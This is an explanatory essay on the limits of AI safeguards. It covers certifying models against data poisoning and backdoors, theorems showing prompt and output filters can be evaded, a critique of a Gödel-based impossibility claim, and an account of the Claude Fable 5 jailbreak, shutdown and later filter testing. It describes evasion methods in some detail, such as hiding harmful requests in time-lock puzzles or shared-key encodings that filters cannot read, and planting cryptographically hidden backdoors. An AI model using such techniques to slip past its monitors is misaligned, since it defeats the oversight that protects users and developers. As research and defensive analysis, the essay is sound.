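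Training k models, each on a kth of the data, takes about as much computation in total as training one model of the same size on all of it. Answering a query takes k times as much computation as it would with one model, because every model has to vote.

Language models are harder to certify because every word they produce affects the words that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) published the first guarantees for generated text. These guarantee either that no word will change or that an attacker can't induce a particular harmful output. The second kind is more practical, since most changes of wording are harmless. For models that call software tools, they certified outputs against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. In their tests of actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below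 6%. They describe the time each answer takes as an open problem.

Their guarantees cover post-training data. Extending them to web text would mean replacing one capable model with hundreds of tiny ones. To withstand 250 added documents, the vote needs at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's training text 501 ways leaves each model about 520 million tokens, which by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 26 million parameters.

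### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Backdoors also have a legitimate use. A developer can plant one in its own model as a watermark, then identify stolen copies by their answers to secret trigger inputs. A method that removed every backdoor would also remove these watermarks.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learnable classification task allows at least one of a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack. The watermark is one that thieves with limited computing power can neither remove nor detect. The defence is an accurate model that either answers an attacker's inputs mostly correctly or detects that it is under attack. The transferable attack produces ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender with comparable resources, without the attacker ever seeing the defender's model.

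The proof models watermarking as a game between an owner and someone trying to remove the watermark. If the remover does well enough when both sides play optimally, the remover's strategy can serve as a defence against attackers. Otherwise, the owner's strategy gives either a watermark or a transferable attack.

In the theorem, one side's computing budget is roughly the square of the other's. Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if an attacker can run T steps of computation, about T² steps are enough to build a defence whenever one exists. This is feasible against a weak attacker but not a strong one, since defending against 10¹⁵ steps would take 10³⁰. For simple enough classes of function, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

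Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, later showed that classification doesn't need the watermark option. With a roughly quadratic gap in resources, every learnable task has either a defence or a transferable attack. They call this good news either way, because defenders can use the defence if it exists and stop trying if it doesn't. But a bank or hospital can't learn from the theorem which case it is in.

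Tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text, can be different. Gluch and colleagues constructed one that, under cryptographic assumptions, has neither a transferable attack nor a defence in the form of a fixed model when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed at this task by doing extra computation after seeing each input. They designed the task for the proof, so the result is little guide to how much extra computation protects a chatbot.

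### Which promises can rest on tests

A buyer can measure a model's average accuracy without trusting the seller. About 10,000 random examples that the seller hasn't seen are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Tests can also show that a known trigger no longer works, but they can't show that a model has no backdoor, because a trigger may be too rare to turn up by chance and a malicious trainer may have hidden it cryptographically.

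That promise has to rest on where the model and its data came from. One option for the model is verified training, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach suits a buyer renting computers better than one paying for expertise who can't specify the procedure.

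Verified training doesn't protect against poisoned data, because a correctly executed training run on poisoned text still produces a backdoored model. Hu and colleagues therefore want developers to treat the source of pretraining data as part of a model's security. This is realistic for post-training data, because a developer can often commission the examples, record who wrote them and use voting to limit the damage from a few bad contributors. Nobody can currently offer the same assurance for trillions of tokens from the web.

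## Two theorems on the limits of prompt filters

Developers can't guarantee that everything a model has learned from the web is safe, so they usually add filters that block harmful prompts before they reach the model or harmful outputs before they reach the user. Attackers try to get past these filters with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent.

Two recent papers argue that no filter can stop every jailbreak. One proves this for fast filters and specially constructed models. The other, which NIST announced in June 2026, has a gap in the last step of its proof.

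### Filters that run much faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter's designer can test any prompts on the model beforehand, but the finished filter must classify each new prompt without full access to the model's parameters.

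The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. The innocent prompts must be varied, too. If a bank's chatbot answers only 500 fixed questions, a filter can compare each prompt with the list, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes little computation to create but much more to open, and its creator chooses how much. The steps for opening it have to happen one after another, so using more computers doesn't open it faster.

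In the best-known puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. To find the key, a solver squares r, squares the result and so on, t times in all. Nobody knows a much faster way without the primes, but whoever chose them can use them to shrink the exponent first. If n has 2,048 bits and t is a billion, the shortcut takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of a billion.

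In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one noticeably better than by guessing. On innocent prompts, the model almost always behaves as it did before Ball and colleagues modified it, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

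They built this model for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, but not that any existing chatbot has this weakness. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had once looked theoretical. This example is a good reason for caution, especially for customers who can't inspect the model they are buying, but it isn't evidence that any particular model is vulnerable.

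Two further versions of the theorem defeat slower filters as well, by letting the model cooperate with the attacker.

| What the model and the attacker share | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those much faster than the model | The squaring puzzle takes a long time to open |
| A public key, which the filter also knows | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Public-key encryption is secure |
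| A secret key | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |

The last two cases are closely related to the undetectable backdoors that a malicious trainer can plant. If the model and the attacker share a long enough secret, the attacker can use it to hide a single request. This doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the filter.

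The other results are computational and could stop holding. A large quantum computer could find the primes and open the squaring puzzle quickly. Newer puzzles based on lattice problems may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with those.

### What a cheap filter can promise

If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1, so the exact cutoff is unknown. If t is a trillion, for example, the theorem covers filters that use less than about 6% of the model's time when ε is 0.9, but only those that use less than a millionth when ε is 0.5. A company with a filter a hundred times faster than its model therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the filter is too weak.

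Still, the proof shows why giving the filter more time helps. The attacker needs a puzzle that takes too long for the filter to solve but not for the model, and fewer such puzzles exist as the filter's time approaches the model's. A filter that uses 1% of the model's computation adds only 1% to the computation for each answer, but it is guaranteed to catch only requests that it can recognise as harmful with that much work. A filter with as much time as the model could solve the same puzzles, but it would roughly double the computation and might delay every answer.

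### Filters on outputs

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter, because it sees both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that it can still fail, even if it runs for longer than the model. For every model, they construct another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones.

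The measure of harm is the weak point of this result. It represents what would happen if somebody acted on the output, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. In the proof, an output counts as harmful if it conceals a harmful message in a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. Ball and colleagues have therefore defined harm so that it is hard to detect. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

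This makes the theorem more relevant to AI systems that give complicated advice than to chatbots that might reveal dangerous information. If a user can understand a dangerous answer immediately, a filter with similar abilities should be able to understand it too. The exceptions are users who hold a secret key and users who can spend a week of computation on one answer, which a filter that checks millions of answers a day can't do.

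Some filters rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues show that this defense fails if the attacker can use a text watermark (a hidden pattern in the wording) that survives the filter's edits. But no known watermark provably survives every possible edit, so a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly might still destroy the hidden request.

### Can judgment come from outside the model?

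Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This means developers can't make a powerful but untrusted model safe by relying on a separate program to judge harm from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

Ball and colleagues direct this partly at a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

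One possible reason is that the two systems would do different jobs. A system that only makes predictions might be easier to trust than one that acts, but somebody may still want one that acts. The philosophical conclusion also goes further than the theorems, which show that some models can defeat outside filters but don't show that a model with built-in judgment would judge well. The theorems do support giving a filter more computing time and access to the model's internal workings, since the main proof depends on the filter lacking both.

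### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include filters and any other rules that restrict what a system does. The trade press repeated the claim in articles such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

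The proof, first set out in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), relies on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms can settle every statement about whole numbers if the axioms cover basic arithmetic and a machine can list them. Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem from Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974).

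Chaitin's version concerns how far a computer can compress a string of symbols. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings cannot be compressed much, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

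Chaitin's theorem is that for any reliable set of axioms there is a number c such that no proof from those axioms can show that a specific string x has complexity K(x) > c, although infinitely many strings do. The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above one million bits, and then prints that string. The program might be 10,000 bits long, plus 20 bits to write down the number one million. If it found such a proof, it would print the string using only 10,020 bits, which contradicts the proof, so no such proof exists.

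Vassilev applies this to the set of prompts that a policy forbids. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words, so it contains prompts of arbitrarily high complexity. He describes the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. By Chaitin's argument, the checker can never accept some true statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". He concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

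### The gap in the last step

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the statement the checker can't prove is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the digit 7. One line of code catches all of these prompts, even though there are infinitely many and some are so complex that the checker can't prove how complex they are. The same proof would also apply to a filter that blocks every prompt, which no attacker can evade. Ball and colleagues exclude that filter by requiring filters to be useful, but Vassilev's theorem has no such requirement.

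A further problem is that Vassilev's version of the search program goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length, so it has to recognise them. A program that can recognise every forbidden prompt is already a perfect filter. Chaitin's search goes through proofs instead, so Vassilev could probably repair this step, but the result would still be a theorem about compression.

Vassilev gives a separate proof for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The proof has two cases. In one, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, so the statement about complexity is false. He counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but a checker that rejects a false statement is working correctly.

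If prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of forbidden prompts would also be a finite set of guardrails, and in principle it would catch every forbidden prompt. But the list would be impossibly long, since an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ prompts of 1,000 characters. Vassilev is right that nobody could test them all, but that is because there are too many, not because of Gödel's theorems.

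Chaitin's number c doesn't measure how strong a set of guardrails is, so it can't show that a longer set of rules would handle more complex prompts. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) shows that c doesn't measure the power of a set of axioms, because its value depends on how one chooses to number the possible programs, and for any set of axioms some numbering makes it zero.

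Hasan (2026), who credits Vassilev as an inspiration, is more explicit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. He correctly shows that no fixed verifier can prove statements of the form "this behaviour complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. But he then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviours of high complexity, which ignores that the theorem requires the verifier to prove the complexity as well as the compliance. If the policy requires only that an answer's last bit be 0, half of all answers comply, and a verifier can certify each of them by checking that bit, however complex the rest is.

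There seems to be no published rebuttal of Vassilev's proof as of early December 2026. The closest is a general caution in *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) that such limits concern guarantees for all inputs, or proofs within one system, and "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". Even if such a theorem is valid, a filter could still be right about every prompt people actually send.

Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. People can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, and the same sentence can be innocent or harmful depending on who is asking and why. A filter that receives only the words can't always distinguish the two cases. This makes it plausible that every useful filter for ordinary language misses some harmful requests, but it isn't a mathematical proof.

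### Safe programs that a strict gate must reject

A correct theorem of this type needs an unprovable statement about safety itself. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives one, though for computer programs instead of prompts. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gate decides from the code alone whether each one may run. The gate admits a program only if the gate's rulebook provides evidence of safety that a machine can check in finite time. The simplest rule forbids one operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe.

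Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, but watching a program for a thousand steps doesn't show what it will do next. For example, a program could test the even numbers above 2 one by one and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and as of November 2026 nobody had proved it.

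Pérez-Acle shows that every rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must also leave out some safe ones. If the code that checks its evidence is n bits long, one of the missing programs is only about n bits long. The proof constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A reliable rulebook therefore never certifies it, which means the search never succeeds, the safe stays closed, and the gate can't admit the program even though it is safe.

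So the theorem is about safe programs that are wrongly rejected, whereas Vassilev's claim is about harmful prompts that get through. A strict gate can keep out every unsafe program, but it is less useful because it also rejects some safe ones. In tests on every possible toy machine of a given size, a gate that admitted only machines without the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

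Other rules are harder to enforce. No rulebook can certify every program whose published output doesn't depend on a secret, or identify every program whose output does. The same limits apply to the rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

Hasan suggests avoiding such limits by requiring every output to come with a proof of compliance. This makes checking easier, but Pérez-Acle points out that such a gate still rejects infinitely many safe programs, because they have no proof that its rules would accept.

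A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gate can run the program for the full time and see what it does. But no method that is always right can be much faster than that in the worst case, because an attacker can write a program that runs the gate's own check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check predicts. A faster check therefore gives a weaker guarantee, as with Ball and colleagues' filters. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against such self-checking programs, with limits of 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the full run was always right, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

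Such programs rarely arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. These figures are reassuring about honest mistakes but are weak evidence about attackers, who can write such programs deliberately.

In practice, the gate can reject some safe programs. It only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Linux has a gate like this for eBPF programs, which extend the core of the operating system, and it rejects any that it can't prove safe. Alternatively, the system can let a program run and block any forbidden operation it attempts. Pérez-Acle also advises writing rules about things a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record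 can prove that the program complied.

The theorem requires a precise definition of the forbidden operation. A computer can detect an attempt to open a certain file, but no similar test exists for harmful advice, so a chatbot's developer can't use the theorem to work out how good a prompt filter can be.

### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his proof. He recommends that red teams, testers who play the attacker, keep searching for prompts that get past the guardrails, and that developers keep updating the guardrails to block them. He also advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Help Net Security quotes a similar recommendation from Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, who wants every change to a model or its instructions to trigger a set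 of test attacks automatically.

Defenders aim to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. In computer security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor, and raising it is a more realistic goal than building a filter that nobody can evade. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that it shows must exist, so defenders can still make the search harder.

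Defenders can also deter attacks by making them cost more than they yield, but this is difficult when many systems share a weakness. Suppose a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and earns the attacker $10,000 from each company it works on. The attacker makes a profit if it works on at least six companies. Vassilev warns that attackers usually reuse a flaw on other systems soon after somebody finds it, so a company's safety depends partly on how quickly its competitors share what they discover. And a hostile government may not care whether an attack makes money.

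When developers constantly update a filter, each new rule can block some innocent prompts as well as attacks, so they need to measure how many of each the filter blocks.

Limiting the damage is the only part of the advice that still helps after a filter has failed, and it can sometimes come with a guarantee. For example, a chatbot without access to customer records can't reveal them, whatever prompt it receives.

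## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that attackers would probably find some way past the model's filters. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic shut it down for every customer. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was and what a developer should have to promise before releasing such a model.

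### The release and the shutdown

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend important software. Fable 5, the public version, had filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including both justified blocks and false alarms.

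Before the release, outsiders in a paid testing program spent over 1,000 hours testing the filters and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute examined the model only briefly but made progress towards one.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had got past the filters. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Each account of the next day comes from only one side. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the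 company 90 minutes to take it down, and didn't explain the threat.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the directive the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet such models before release, but participation was voluntary.

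On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

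Anthropic made these comparisons itself, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the shutdown, described the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and didn't mention the exploit code. The omission matters less if a small model can write the same code, but it gave officials a reason not to rely on Anthropic's word.

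Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic after it showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask, and that the government's reaction was out of proportion. Dozens of other security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*, and some specialists in export controls doubted that the ban was legal.

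The case for taking the bypass more seriously comes mostly from unnamed sources. Some told Axios that it gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor couldn't determine what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

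This bypass seems to have been minor, based on the published evidence, but nearly all of that evidence came from Anthropic or from people it had shown the report.

### Two standards for a safe release

Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Its goal, stated on the day of the launch, was to make them slow and costly enough to find that it could stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

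The government published no standard, and anonymous remarks are the main evidence of what officials wanted. One official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, which implies that the safeguards should have been impossible to bypass. Axios also mentioned models that nobody can jailbreak as one way to end the dispute, but said they may not be achievable.

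| | Standard implied by the official's complaint | Anthropic's stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Nobody can bypass the safeguards | Bypasses are either narrow or expensive to find, and the company stops them before they cause harm on a large scale |
| What would break it | Any bypass | A cheap universal jailbreak, or large-scale misuse that the company fails to stop |
| How to check it | One success by a tester disproves it | Testers can estimate the cost of an attack, but only the company sees most of the misuse |
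| Main weakness | Nobody knows how to meet it with a useful model | It doesn't say how slow or how costly |

The best argument for the officials is that on June 12 nobody knew how much the technique could do. Amazon had reported it within two days of the release, so worse techniques might soon have followed. One official said that models at this level should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own systems in time. A pause of a few weeks is a minor loss if the alternative is a wave of attacks on unprepared systems. The company that sells the model is also a poor judge of whether to withdraw it.

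Another source close to the government's thinking suggested a less demanding standard, saying the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. A company can promise to respond quickly to reported problems even if it can't rule them out. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Anthropic's best argument is that it never promised to prevent every narrow jailbreak. It had warned that they would occur, as they do with every other developer's safeguards, and it argued that withdrawing models over them would stop nearly all new releases. The company also says that the government explicitly approved the release, although a source close to the company had earlier said only that the government hadn't objected. Officials say Anthropic failed to honor the executive order.

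Anthropic is right that the stricter standard is unrealistic for a model that answers ordinary questions about software. The theorems about filters support this, but they don't prove it for any existing chatbot. Anthropic's own goal is more realistic, but too vague to count as a guarantee. Without a figure for the cost of an attack or the time needed to detect one, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has met that goal.

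### The new filter and its false alarms

Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block a new one.

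Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only source for that assessment.

The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found coding more restricted after the model's return and couldn't get answers to basic biology questions. The article also discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board.

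Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material inside this margin, and Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got no further. A wider margin makes it harder for attackers to reach harmful material, but it also blocks more legitimate requests, even when nobody is attacking.

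Deciding where the margin should end is hard because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but not from finding simpler ones. What counts as a harmful answer therefore depends on what those other models can do, so the rule φ for acceptable results in Villa and colleagues' security game would change whenever another company released a better model.

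Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- Designated agencies will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards too.
- The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
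- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These commitments give officials more evidence of their own, which they lacked in June. They don't set how bad a test result must be to stop a release.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that "jailbreak" can mean anything from a harmless curiosity to the loss of every safeguard. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in July. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

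The level depends on the sum of four scores:

| Criterion | High score if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, compared with the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

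Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The Amazon technique would be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, because every other model tested could do the same.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

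This makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to overall risk, but it also means that a company's scores improve when its competitors' models are poorly protected. If several developers sold equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what attackers could already do. Every company could then report low severity while the total risk was high.

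The scale also leaves open who assigns the scores. Gleave, whose organization FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, and that they alone decide when to fix a problem.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, and lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the proposal may have grown out of the July draft, but no published link between the two has been found. It is still a proposal, and there is no sign yet that governments have agreed to act on its ratings.

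### What deployed filters cost

The best public measurements of such filters come from two Anthropic papers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One filter checked prompts and another checked answers as the protected model produced them.

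They offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got the prototype to answer ten test questions. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

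An improved version was much more useful. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation for each answer. However, the human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype. Citing their testing alongside the improved version's low refusal rate would combine the best results of two different systems.

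Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In the table, a serious weakness is a technique that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. A universal jailbreak is one that got it to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation, relative to the first design |
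|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 (27 hours each on average) | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 (100 hours) | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| The same, with a probe as the cheap filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. If the first design needed about as much computation as the one from 2025, the last one adds less than 1% to the computation needed for an answer. The probe also has access to the model's internals, which Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes a filter lacks.

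The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

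These results don't transfer directly to Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Programmers routinely ask about security flaws for legitimate reasons, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent. This probably explains much of why Fable 5's filters trigger so much more often, although its figure of up to 5% is for sessions and the papers' figures are for refused queries.

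### Detecting misuse after the filters fail

Anthropic also promises to notice successful attacks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which asks Claude to judge the safety of each conversation after it has answered. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI checker considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it gave high priority. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. These percentages measure agreement with the checker, so they don't count misuse that both Claude and the checker missed.

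Detecting attacks also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic now keeps business customers' conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks that span many requests. It promises to log all human access to the data and not to train new models on it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases that the company disrupted up to August. Only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and the company could report only the misuse it had detected.

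### What "1,000 hours of testing" promises

Hours of expert effort are one way to measure a filter's work factor. But if outsiders test a filter for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak, it doesn't follow that finding one takes 1,000 hours.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, once every M hours on average. The probability that they find none in T hours is

e^(−T/M).

With T = 1,000, this is about 5% when M is 334. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an average below about 330 hours. At $100 an hour, 330 hours of work costs $33,000, and ten people could do it in a week. That cost is enough to discourage an amateur but not a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

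The calculation also assumes that hours worked by different people are interchangeable. In the 2025 test, the average participant worked for about 26 hours. If finding an attack requires one person to spend 100 hours getting to know a system, 183 people with 26 hours each may never find it. A $15,000 bounty may also attract less effort than a real attack would justify.

Even an accurate figure goes out of date. Once a technique is published, the next attacker spends minutes instead of weeks, which is why the severity scale scores discoverability separately. AI models that can search for jailbreaks let attackers do more with each hour of human effort. Every change to the filter or the model also makes old results less relevant. The pre-release testing of Fable 5 was done on the filters of June 9, and customers have used a different set since July 1.

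Estimating the cost of an attack in dollars addresses some of these problems, because the estimate can include automated attacks and be compared across companies. In July, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

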